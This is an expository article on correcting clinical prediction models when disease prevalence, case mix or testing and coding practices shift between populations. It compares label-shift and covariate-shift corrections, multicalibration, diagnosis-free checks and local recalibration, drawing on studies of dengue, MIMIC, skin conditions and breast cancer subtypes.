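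Milder disease can also hide a rise in prevalence completely. Suppose prevalence among the older patients rises from 40% to 50%, but many of the new cases are mild, so the model's sensitivity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The false positive rate stays at 0.2. Then

share flagged = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

estimated prevalence = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 40%

The model flags the same share of patients as before, so the hospital would leave every predicted risk unchanged. But the share of patients who are sick has risen from 20% to 33% among the unflagged and from 70% to 75% among the flagged. Even if the hospital knew the true prevalence, the odds correction would give 27% for unflagged patients, which is too low, and 78% for flagged patients, which is too high. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it cannot account for a change in how the disease presents.

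Whether severity falls as prevalence rises depends on why prevalence rose. When a test moves between settings, Usher-Smith and colleagues expect disease to be typically more advanced, and sensitivity higher, where the disease is more common. If sensitivity among the older patients had risen to 0.8, the model would have flagged 50% of them, and the estimate would have been 60% instead of 50%.

The evidence does not settle the direction. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang et al., 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests and found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage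 point rise in prevalence. For the older patients, a ten-point rise in prevalence would then add roughly one to five points to the false positive rate, and the estimate would be too high by about the same amount. An error of one point is tolerable, but five points is half of the change the hospital is trying to measure.

Conditioning on age deals with part of the spectrum effect. Older patients can have more advanced disease than younger ones without causing a problem, as long as this is equally true in the source and the target. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If a target population had more high blood pressure only because it was older, correcting separately by age would remove much of the resulting error. It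 would not correct for a change in severity, or in other illnesses, among people of the same age.

### Changes in who gets tested

Doctors confirm many diagnoses with a test that they order for only some patients. The data then record patients as sick only if they were tested and found to be sick, so a new testing policy can change the features of patients recorded as sick without any change in the disease.

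*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes an extreme case. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive procedure called cardiac catheterisation. The researchers trained three neural networks on electrocardiograms from catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, the networks had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. For patients whose doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome, and the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance.

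Unstable angina, a form of acute coronary syndrome, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as their symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be sick, and a network given only the ECG can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of disease. Under the most selective testing rule in the paper's simulation, being tested raises the odds of ECG-invisible disease about sixfold for a patient with the most reassuring ECG, and not at all for a patient with the most worrying one. Among untested patients with the most reassuring ECG, the odds are about a fifth of those in the whole population.

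Part of the drop in AUC may come from the change of outcome, since cardiac events can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome. But AUC also differed between models trained on different diagnoses and tested against the same outcome. It was 0.680 to 0.709 for models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG, and 0.310 for one trained on unstable angina.

A reversal like this would make any of the label-shift corrections fail. If the model flags healthy target patients more often than sick ones, a rise in prevalence lowers the share flagged, so the estimator produces a fall in prevalence instead. Conditioning on age does not help if the testing policy changes within an age group, for example because a hospital starts to test older people with vague symptoms. Ulichney and Coston show how to allow for selective testing when evaluating a model under covariate shift,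 assuming that the decision to test depends only on recorded features. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested directly with observable data.

### How hospitals record age and diagnoses

Few conditioning variables have better data quality than age, because hospitals record nearly every patient's date of birth. Age can be less precise in research databases, since American privacy rules usually require them to merge all ages above 89 into one category.

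Other candidate variables are much less consistent across hospitals. To condition on diabetes, for example, a hospital would have to rely on diagnostic codes. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared such codes with a reference standard. The middle half of the sensitivities ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%. Suppose 20% of patients have diabetes at two hospitals whose codes have those two sensitivities and no false positives. Among patients without a diabetes code, 12% would have diabetes at the first hospital and 2% at the second, so the "no diabetes" group would contain a different mix of patients at each.

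Another drawback of laboratory values is that doctors order the tests for only some patients. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) proposes checks for this selective measurement. One tests whether the decision to measure a value depends on the patient's other features, and it doesn't require diagnoses. Another requires diagnoses because it compares the observed risks of unmeasured patients with those predicted by a model fitted to measured patients.

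Consistent ages do not help if the meaning of the diagnosis changes. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) studied patients with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals. Between 2005 and 2013, codes for acute kidney failure in these patients rose from 322 to 547 per 10,000 admissions, while cases that met a fixed definition based on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, fell from 354 to 260. Staff had begun to code milder cases, and the average rise in creatinine among patients with the code dropped from 1.99 to 1.49 mg/dL. They also coded more of the cases that met the fixed definition, 87.5% compared with 59.3% at the start. Recorded prevalence therefore rose while the recorded disease became milder, as in the calculation above.

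One defence of the correction is that it never uses the target diagnoses, so new coding habits cannot affect it unless codes are among the features. It estimates the prevalence of the disease as defined in the source data. A model trained on the 2005 codes and relying on creatinine might well have given a falling prevalence by 2013. That estimate would have disagreed sharply with the 2013 codes but reflected the state of patients' kidneys more accurately. The defence is fair if the source data come from a period of stable coding, but if they span several years of changing habits, the source label already mixes two standards.

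A new code system does not always change a disease's estimated prevalence. *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* found that Canada's move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 did not significantly affect the estimated prevalence of most of the chronic conditions it covered, though an earlier move to ICD-9 did. Sepsis estimates look less stable. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* reports that a rise in severe sepsis coincided with the American switch to ICD-10, and that the use of explicit sepsis codes tripled, an increase that began years before the switch.

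Billing incentives may affect recorded prevalence as much as the code system does. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* notes that many institutions encourage clinicians to record as much of a patient's complexity as possible for billing. Most Americans move to Medicare, the public insurance programme, at 65, so a change in incentives under one insurer but not another could shift recorded prevalence only above or only below that age, even if the true prevalence of the disease stays the same.

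### Two explanations for the same data

Unlabelled data cannot reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the model now flags 45% of the older patients instead of 40%. Under label shift, the sensitivity and false positive rate have not changed, so prevalence is

(0.45 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 50%

Under covariate shift, the risks have not changed. In the source, 70% of flagged patients and 20% of unflagged patients are sick, so prevalence is

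0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 42.5%

| Share of older target patients | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| Healthy and flagged | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Sick and not flagged | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Healthy and not flagged | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| All flagged | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| All sick | 50.0% | 42.5% |

The hospital sees only the share of patients flagged, which is 45% in both columns. Data from a million more unlabelled patients would make that estimate more precise but would not help the hospital choose between the columns. Other explanations also fit, such as prevalence staying at 40% while the false positive rate rose to 0.28.

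According to *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), every analyst first learns how a classifier's scores relate to the labels in one dataset, and then has to choose which part of this relationship to assume is stable in the next. Different assumptions call for different estimators. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, extend the impossibility result of Chen and colleagues from prevalence to prediction sets, which list several plausible diagnoses instead of one. Assuming label shift or covariate shift can restore the guarantee, but only by ruling out other kinds of shift in advance.

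*Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (Miller and Futoma, 2023) compares the two assumptions on a large American telephone health survey. Miller and Futoma trained models on respondents from Colorado or Utah and estimated the prevalence of four conditions in the other states. The covariate-shift method averaged the predicted risks, and the label-shift method used EM. Both used recalibrated models. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true prevalence.

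| Source state and condition | No adjustment | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, high blood pressure | 22.3 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Colorado, diabetes | 28.5 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Colorado, high cholesterol | 12.8 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Colorado, depression | 18.2 | 14.3 | 27.8 |
| Utah, high blood pressure | 21.0 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Utah, diabetes | 19.0 | 7.1 | 36.4 |
| Utah, high cholesterol | 17.2 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
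| Utah, depression | 28.5 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

The covariate-shift method was more accurate than the label-shift method in six of the eight comparisons and always better than no adjustment. The label-shift method was worse than no adjustment in two. The covariate-shift method's advantage is unsurprising because the features included income, education, insurance and age, which are not symptoms of the conditions. However, the results for high blood pressure cast doubt on any simple rule for choosing between the assumptions. Label shift was the better assumption when Colorado was the source and the worse one when Utah was, although the condition and the features were the same.

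Miller and Futoma did not test a correction within age groups. Such a correction would still have required income and insurance to stay stable, but not age.

### Multicalibration

A hospital that assumes covariate shift can also condition on age, but for a different purpose. In the earlier example of an ageing population, average risk rises from 30% to 36% although the risk at each age stays the same. A model that ignores age and gives everyone a risk of 30% would miss the change.

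Multicalibration prevents this error. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) and defines it as calibration at every level of predicted risk within every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, as women and people over 60 do, and the definition allows larger errors in smaller groups. A multicalibrated model would predict a risk of 20% for the young patients in the example and 40% for the old ones, so its average prediction in the new population would be the correct 36%.

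Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply this to estimating prevalence with any imperfect classifier, from a diagnostic test to a large language model. They show that estimators that rely on fixed error rates are biased under covariate shift, and that multicalibration is enough to remove the bias. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimating employment across American states from census survey data and in classifying political texts from four countries with a language model, though neither application was medical. Linder and colleagues add that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ.

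Multicalibration does not require developers to see the target population in advance. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source patients to match the target. *HappyMap* (2023) explains a result by Kim and colleagues that a multicalibrated model's average prediction will be accurate in the target population without reweighting if the correct weights belong to the family of functions used for multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites evidence that such models match and often beat reweighting, both overall and within subgroups. In *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, Ye and Li (2024) extend the approach to survival times, motivated by health studies that under-represent some patients.

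Multicalibration by age does not fully correct for a change in prevalence within an age group. When prevalence falls from 20% to 10% in the young and rises from 40% to 50% in the old, a model multicalibrated by age in the source population will still predict average risks of about 20% and 40% if the features are uninformative. If they are informative, the predictions will adjust only partly. Multicalibration assumes that the risk for a patient of a given age and features is stable, whereas the conditional correction is for cases where that risk has changed.

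Real populations may need correction for both covariate shift and a change in prevalence. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) designed a reweighting method for covariate shift and tried it on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital. The rate of cardiac arrest had also changed over time, so they added a separate adjustment term, which they could fit only because they knew the outcomes. Multicalibration also helps prepare a model for prevalence correction, because it provides the calibration that EM requires within each age group.

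### Checks that need no diagnoses

If the label-shift assumption holds, the target patients must look like a mixture of the source's sick and healthy patients, which a hospital can check with unlabelled data. A single yes-or-no flag barely tests this, because some mixture fits any share of patients flagged between the false positive rate and the sensitivity. A model with several risk levels provides a stronger test, because the same mixture must fit the share of patients at every level.

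The next table divides the older patients into three risk levels and counts high and medium risk as flagged. In both targets, prevalence has risen to 50% and sensitivity has fallen to 0.6, as in the case of milder disease. In target A, the sick have mostly moved from high to medium risk. In target B, a fifth of the sick now look exactly like healthy people.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
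|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients, source | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Healthy patients, source | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| All patients, source | 19% | 21% | 60% |
| All patients, target A | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% |
| All patients, target B | 19% | 21% | 60% |

Target A fails the check because more than 30% of its patients are at medium risk, which no mixture of the source groups can produce. A hospital could also detect the problem by estimating prevalence twice. Counting both high and medium risk as flagged gives 40%, but counting only high risk gives (0.075 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05), or 7%. Under label shift, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

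Target B passes every check because its patients have exactly the same distribution of risks as the source. Both estimates are 40%, which is ten percentage points too low. If the fifth of sick patients who look healthy do so in every recorded feature, a test using all 308 MIMIC features would also fail to detect the change, however large the sample.

Miller and Futoma turned the idea of a mixture check into a single number, the propensity coherence score. It compares two estimates of the probability that a patient with given features comes from the target and not the source. For the first, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart. The second follows from label shift:

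odds of being from the target = (target patients / source patients) × (w₁ × risk + w₀ × (1 − risk))

Here the risk is the source model's prediction, and w₁ and w₀ are the odds correction's weights for patients with and without the disease. If label shift holds and the models are accurate, the two estimates agree for every patient. The score measures their average disagreement, so it should then be close to zero.

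In the example where the model flags 45% of older patients, w₁ is 1.25 and w₀ is 0.83. With equal numbers of source and target patients, the formula gives a flagged patient odds of 1.25 × 0.7 + 0.83 × 0.3, or 1.125, of coming from the target group. A direct comparison of the flag rates gives the same odds, 45 / 40. The score based on that flag is therefore zero, even if covariate shift is the true explanation and prevalence is 42.5%.

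With richer features, the score is more informative. Miller and Futoma created shifts that ranged from pure covariate shift to pure label shift, first in simulated data and then in survey answers about high blood pressure. The score fell towards zero as the data approached label shift, and in the survey data it closely tracked the quality of the prevalence estimate. But the score worked only when the model's probabilities were well calibrated. Otherwise it sometimes rose when it should have fallen, so a high score may mean that the model needs recalibrating rather than that the label shift assumption is wrong.

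Miller and Futoma leave practical guidance on using the score to future work. A hospital could set its own threshold by repeatedly resampling source patients to match the estimated target prevalence and calculating the score each time, which would show how high scores get by chance. To test the assumption behind a correction by age, it would have to do this separately in each age group. Chance alone would produce high scores in a small group, so only a gross violation would stand out. In a very large group, the score would detect differences too small to affect any patient's treatment.

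## Corrections tested on populations that really differ

Data from different countries or hospital units can show whether a correction's assumptions hold in practice, which resampled data cannot. Few studies have checked a label-shift correction against the truth in such populations. Some check the estimated prevalence, while others check the corrected risks or performance within subgroups, and a correction that does well on one of these may not do well on the others.

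### Five groups of dengue patients

Dengue is a mosquito-borne infection that is hard to identify in the first few days of illness. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) used five public datasets of patients with fever or suspected dengue. They trained a logistic regression on each dataset to predict dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count, then applied each model to the other datasets.

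| Country | Patients | Ages | Share with dengue | AUC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 5,726 | 1–15 | 29.7% | 0.83 |
| Indonesia | 1,486 | 1–98 | 31.4% | 0.89 |
| Philippines | 1,573 | 1–85 | 16.3% | 0.85 |
| Thailand | 257 | 6 months–15 | 60.7% | 0.82 and 0.86 |
| Malaysia | 368 | Adults | 45.4% | 0.74 |

The Thai data have two AUCs because the children had blood tests on two days. Lu and colleagues treated each day as a separate dataset, which gave 28 source-target pairs.

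Under label shift, each model's AUC would have stayed the same in every country, apart from chance variation. Instead, the AUCs in new datasets ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. The lowest came from a model trained on Thai children and applied to Indonesians of all ages. When Lu and colleagues removed adults from the Indonesian and Filipino test data, the models trained on children ranked patients better. Every pair of training and test datasets with similar age ranges then had an AUC above 0.75.

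### Corrected risks when the prevalence is known

The prevalence odds are about 8 times as high in Thailand as in the Philippines, so under label shift, a predicted risk of 20% in the Philippines should become 66% in Thailand.

Lu and colleagues first applied the odds correction using the true prevalence of each target. They measured how well the corrected risks fit the diagnoses by deviance, which is lower when the fit is better. The correction lowered the deviance in 20 of the 28 pairs. In some of the other eight, the two prevalences may have been so similar that the correction changed little. Otherwise, a correction that uses the exact prevalence should worsen the fit only if the source model was badly calibrated or something besides prevalence had changed.

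The calibration plots covered each test set as a whole, so they could not show whether the corrected risks were accurate for each age group in the datasets that included both children and adults.

In *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) also supplied the true prevalence, but they checked error rates within a subgroup instead of calibration. They used a prostate cancer trial in which all 743 participants had a biopsy. High-grade cancer was present in 20% of all participants and 26% of the 94 Black participants. The researchers used data from the whole trial to build classification rules that limited the false positive rate to a chosen level, then applied those rules to the Black participants.

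| Intended false positive rate | Without adjustment | With adjustment | Sensitivity without adjustment | Sensitivity with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The adjustment brought the false positive rate close to its intended level, but the model then missed more cancers. The adjustment used the subgroup's prevalence and unlabelled features, and it assumed that the features affected risk in the same way in both populations.

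An ordinary prevalence correction would not have achieved this. Because high-grade cancer was more common among the Black participants, the correction would have multiplied their predicted odds by about 1.4, and the rule would have flagged even more of them at the same risk cut-off. Qiu and colleagues wanted a fixed false positive rate, which requires a new cut-off, but a hospital that wants accurate risks would have to check calibration separately. The results are imprecise because only about 24 of the Black participants had high-grade cancer.

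### Prevalence estimates that failed

Lu and colleagues then tried to estimate the prevalence of dengue in each target without using its diagnoses. They compared the confusion-matrix estimator, the EM estimator and a simple average of the uncorrected risks. For each pair they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of estimated to true prevalence, so a perfect estimate scores zero.

| Method | Median log ratio | Equivalent error in the estimate |
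|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 0.244 | 28% too high |
| EM | 0.184 | 20% too high |
| Average uncorrected risk | 0.016 | 2% too high |

If the true prevalence were 30%, a confusion-matrix estimator that was off by its median error would put it at 38%, making every patient's corrected odds about 45% too high. Several of the estimator's results were impossible, below zero or above one. Lu and colleagues found none of the three methods reliable, and all did particularly badly on the Thai and Malaysian patients.

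The simple average has the best median log ratio, but this median is misleading because positive and negative errors cancel. Each pair of datasets appears twice, once in each direction, so a method that ignored the target patients and always returned the source prevalence would have a median log ratio of about zero. It would still be wrong by a factor of 3.7 between the Philippines and Thailand, too low in one direction and too high in the other. The average of uncorrected risks has a similar weakness because it tends to stay close to the source prevalence. The median absolute error would have been a fairer comparison.

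### What age can explain

Age differences broke the label-shift assumption in many of these pairs. Age was one of the three features, so the assumption required dengue patients to have the same age distribution in both datasets. This was impossible when the source contained only Vietnamese children and the target only Malaysian adults.

Lu and colleagues did not test whether estimating prevalence separately by age would have fixed the estimates. They also do not make clear whether they used the age-matched test sets to estimate prevalence. But their other results suggest that age was only part of the problem.

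A cut-off that balanced sensitivity and specificity in the source often made one high and the other low in the target. Matching the age ranges often reduced this imbalance, but it persisted for models trained on the Malaysian adults or on the later Thai blood tests. Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the gap between the cut-off and the share of patients with dengue. However, a change in prevalence alone would not have changed sensitivity or specificity. Blood counts among patients with dengue, or among those without it, had probably changed as well.

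The way researchers recruited patients may explain this. The Vietnamese study accepted children who had been ill for less than 72 hours. The Filipino study accepted patients with suspected bloodstream infections and up to 21 days of fever, so its patients without dengue probably had different illnesses. In Thailand, 60 of the 156 dengue patients had a severe form of the disease, either dengue haemorrhagic fever or dengue shock syndrome. Patients of the same age can still differ in these ways.

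Estimating prevalence separately for adults also requires adults in the source dataset. The Vietnamese and Thai datasets have none, so they could not supply an adult sensitivity or false positive rate. Only the Indonesian and Filipino datasets include both children and adults. Researchers could use one as the source and the other as the target, estimate prevalence in each age group, and compare the estimates with the known diagnoses. Both datasets are public.

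Cause-of-death data show more directly that error rates can differ within a single age group. In verbal autopsy, which is used in many poorer countries, interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms and an algorithm assigns a cause of death. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) compared one such algorithm with diagnoses from tissue samples for 570 newborns who died in hospitals in six countries. The algorithm's sensitivity for infection and for complications of birth varied substantially between countries.

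A confusion matrix pooled across the countries would therefore bias the estimated share of deaths from each cause. Separate matrices would avoid this bias, but each combination of country, true cause and assigned cause had fewer than four deaths on average. Pramanik and colleagues used a simpler model of the algorithm's errors. It assumes that the algorithm either identifies the true cause or assigns one of the five causes with probabilities that don't depend on the true cause. This reduces the number of unknown rates from 20 to nine. A larger model then allows departures from this pattern and differences between countries where the data support them.

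### A more accurate estimate in MIMIC-III

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, had more success with MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital database. Their source population was 11,695 patients with private, government or self-pay insurance, and their target population was 4,996 patients with Medicaid or Medicare, two public insurance programmes. All patients in both groups were under 65. The outcome was the SOFA score, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24, rather than a diagnosis. They aimed to estimate the average score among the target patients.

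The method looks for a quantity b(x), calculated from a patient's features, that averages y among patients whose outcome is y. Under label shift this also holds in the target population, so the average of b(x) over all target patients equals their average outcome, however the outcomes are distributed.

For a diagnosis and a single yes-or-no flag, the quantity is

b = (flag − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

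where the flag is 1 or 0. This averages 1 among the sick and 0 among the healthy, and its average over the target patients is the confusion-matrix estimator. With more features, many choices of b(x) are possible. The method uses two rough models to choose a precise one: a model of the outcome given the features, and a guess at how the outcome's distribution has changed. If either or both are wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but still converges on the truth. Lee and colleagues call the method doubly flexible for this reason.

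The database contained the target patients' scores, so the result could be checked. The true average was 3.74, and the doubly flexible estimate was 3.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.60 to 3.92. Reweighting the source patients using the same rough guess about the shift gave 4.05, and its interval did not include the true average. The doubly flexible method also recovered the median and four other percentiles almost exactly.

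These results are much better than those for dengue, but the test was easier. All the patients came from one hospital, with the same laboratories and record system. Doctors also calculate the SOFA score partly from platelet count and blood pressure, both among the 16 features. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between the insurance groups in any feature's distribution, given the score. But testing features separately cannot rule out a change in how they occur together, and it requires outcomes from the target group, which a hospital would not have.

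The MIMIC-III application therefore supports estimating an average outcome under label shift. Lee and colleagues did not use it to correct individual patients' risks, and they did not report results by age or any other subgroup.

### A subtype missing from the target

*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* shows how a plausible prevalence estimate can hide a difference in labels. Its researchers trained a classifier on the activity of 412 genes in 958 patients from METABRIC, a cohort labelled with six tumour subtypes. They applied it to TCGA-BRCA (987 patients) and GSE21653 (266 patients), which are labelled under the PAM50 standard with only five. The missing subtype, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training patients.

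EM estimated the prevalence of claudin-low at 7.5% in TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% in GSE21653, although no patient in either cohort had that label. Both estimates are close to the source prevalence, so neither looks suspicious.

The estimates may be reasonable under the source's definitions, which EM keeps. About 7% of the target patients may have had tumours that METABRIC would have labelled claudin-low but the target cohorts labelled differently. EM cannot supply the target cohorts' labels, so the classifier's answers for these patients still counted as errors.

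The researchers then removed claudin-low from the possible answers and ran the classifier with and without an EM correction for the remaining five subtypes. The Brier score in the table is the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual labels, and the calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Lower values are better for both.

| Cohort and method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
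|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-BRCA, no change | 73.8% | 0.376 | 0.035 |
| TCGA-BRCA, subtype removed | 79.7% | 0.291 | 0.056 |
| TCGA-BRCA, subtype removed and EM | 80.7% | 0.275 | 0.046 |
| GSE21653, no change | 63.2% | 0.492 | 0.084 |
| GSE21653, subtype removed | 68.4% | 0.427 | 0.036 |
| GSE21653, subtype removed and EM | 74.1% | 0.378 | 0.060 |

The EM correction improved accuracy and the Brier score in both cohorts, but it increased calibration error in GSE21653 from 0.036 to 0.060. The Brier score can improve while calibration gets worse because it also depends on how well the model separates the subtypes. In TCGA-BRCA, EM lowered average performance across subtypes because it favoured the most common one.

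The researchers tried to detect missing subtypes automatically in simulated cohorts. A rule based on EM scored 0.995 out of 1 when nothing else had changed, but only 0.543 when prevalence had shifted and the features had changed strongly. Another method produced false positives in 27 of 30 cohorts that contained all six subtypes.

The paper compares subgroups of patients by ancestry. In TCGA-BRCA, removing the claudin-low label raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in 487 White patients and 6.6 points in 136 Black patients. This gain came from removing a label, not from correcting prevalence, so it is not evidence that EM works equally well in both groups.

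### A direct test of the within-group assumption

Schrouff and colleagues tested the assumption that a prevalence correction would need, though they did not estimate prevalence or correct any risks for it. Their skin model, described earlier, covered 26 conditions plus an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 American cases and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia, with known diagnoses in both countries.

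After they reweighted the patients to make age and sex comparable, prevalence still differed for three of the 27 categories. They then matched patients on diagnosis as well and compared the photographs, which the model had reduced to a short list of numbers. This amounts to testing the assumption that p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z), where z is age and sex. The assumption failed. For example, older women with a common type of benign skin growth had a median of three photographs per case in the United States and five in Colombia.

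A correction by age and sex would therefore have relied on a false assumption. The test does not show how much harm this would have done, since a statistically significant difference in photographs may have little effect on estimated prevalence. It is also unclear whether the skin itself looked different, because the number and type of photographs depend partly on the clinic's photography practices.

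Their other example compared 17,641 patients in general intensive care units with 10,442 in cardiac units at the same Boston hospital. The outcome was a stay of more than three days. Even after the researchers matched patients on age and sex, five of 30 existing conditions differed in frequency between the units, and so did treatments. After they also matched patients on conditions and treatments, they found no significant difference in the frequency of long stays or in laboratory values and vital signs.

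Age alone was therefore a poor summary of how the patients differed. Two 70-year-olds might have very different illnesses depending on the unit, as with the care-home residents and other older patients in the earlier example. Grouping patients by existing conditions and treatments as well would help, but the groups would be very small. The general units had 55 older men with a solid tumour who were receiving drugs to support blood pressure, and the cardiac units had 16. A test on so few patients can easily miss a real difference.

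The model's performance by age also changed between units. Its accuracy varied by about seven percentage points across age groups in both, but for patients aged 45 to 64 it went from relatively low to relatively high.

### Age-specific correction between hospitals

A literature search found no study that estimated prevalence by age in one real hospital, used the estimates to correct a model from another, and checked the results against diagnoses. The search was limited, so such a study may exist. The MIMIC experiments of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk do not qualify because their source and target data came from the same records.

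The closest example in practical use comes from verbal autopsy. In *VA-Calibration*, Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe software that corrects estimated causes of death using separate error rates for newborns and for children aged one to 59 months. Seven countries have their own rates, and the rest share a combined set. This is a confusion-matrix correction within age groups, but it estimates the causes of death in a population, not an individual patient's risk. The true causes are unknown in the researchers' main example, a Mozambican survey, so they cannot directly check the corrected share of deaths from each cause.

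Researchers have compared real hospitals under a different assumption, covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 American intensive care admissions, to test their method of adjusting for it. They trained a model at one hospital with fairly typical patients and tested it at three whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* also treats moving a model between hospitals as a problem of covariate shift, for outcomes that include death and length of stay in intensive care.

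Researchers could run the missing test on the eICU data. They could train a model at one hospital, estimate the prevalence in each age band at another hospital without using its diagnoses, and correct the predicted risks. They could then use the diagnoses to check the prevalence estimates and the calibration in each band, and repeat the process with a pooled correction. If they also corrected the risks with the true prevalence in each band, they could separate errors in estimating prevalence from errors caused by a change in the features.

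## Using local diagnoses or published rates instead

A hospital that doubts a prevalence estimate from unlabelled data can establish the diagnoses of a small random sample of its own patients. If that takes too long, it can use published rates by age and sex. Neither method requires the distribution of features within each diagnosis to stay the same. Correcting each patient's risk still requires some assumption about the features, which the hospital can test with local diagnoses but not with published rates.

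### A random sample of diagnosed patients

Suppose a hospital picks 200 patients at random, establishes their diagnoses and finds that 10% have the disease. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. An error of that size would make every patient's corrected odds wrong by about a quarter. The estimate needs no assumption about features because it does not use them. To match its precision, the test from the first section would need about 640 undiagnosed patients, and its error rates would have to be unchanged and known exactly.

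The next table compares 100 diagnosed patients in each of the two age groups with the 500 undiagnosed patients per group from the earlier calculation.

| Group | True prevalence | Standard error, 100 diagnosed (points) | 500 undiagnosed, exact error rates (points) | 500 undiagnosed, error rates from 500 source patients (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Old | 50% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

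The unlabelled estimates look competitive only if the within-group assumption holds. In the earlier example of milder disease among older patients, the unlabelled estimate stays at 40% however many records the hospital adds, whereas a hundred diagnoses would give an estimate near the true 50%.

The hospital can also use the model to choose whom to diagnose, without relying on its error rates. At a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 17% of patients. The hospital could diagnose 80 flagged and 120 unflagged patients, picked at random within each group, and weight each group's disease rate by its share of all patients. The standard error falls to 1.5 percentage points, the same as from diagnosing 400 patients drawn at random. This works even if the model's sensitivity has changed, because the sample directly measures how many flagged and unflagged patients are sick.

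### Recalibrating the intercept and the slope

With diagnoses in hand, a hospital can also refit the model's risks:

log odds of new risk = intercept + slope × log odds of old risk

Intercept recalibration keeps the slope at one and sets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the share of sampled patients who are sick. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that this is close to the odds correction described earlier.

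A single intercept for all patients has the same weakness as any other pooled correction. In the two-age-group example, the average predicted risk is already right, so the fitted intercept would be close to zero. Separate intercepts would be about −0.81 for the young and 0.41 for the old, matching the within-group correction.

The slope must also change if the features separate the sick from the healthy better or worse than they did in the source, as with the milder disease among older patients. The table gives the risks each method would produce with an unlimited number of diagnoses.

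| | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Odds correction with the true prevalence | 78% | 27% | 47% |
| New intercept | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| New intercept and slope | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| Truth | 75% | 33% | 50% |

Changing only the intercept corrects the average predicted risk but leaves predictions too high for flagged patients and too low for the others. The correct slope here is 0.80. *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* describes the same pattern for any slope below one and attributes it to overfitting. Milder disease also produces this pattern, even in a model that fitted the source population perfectly.

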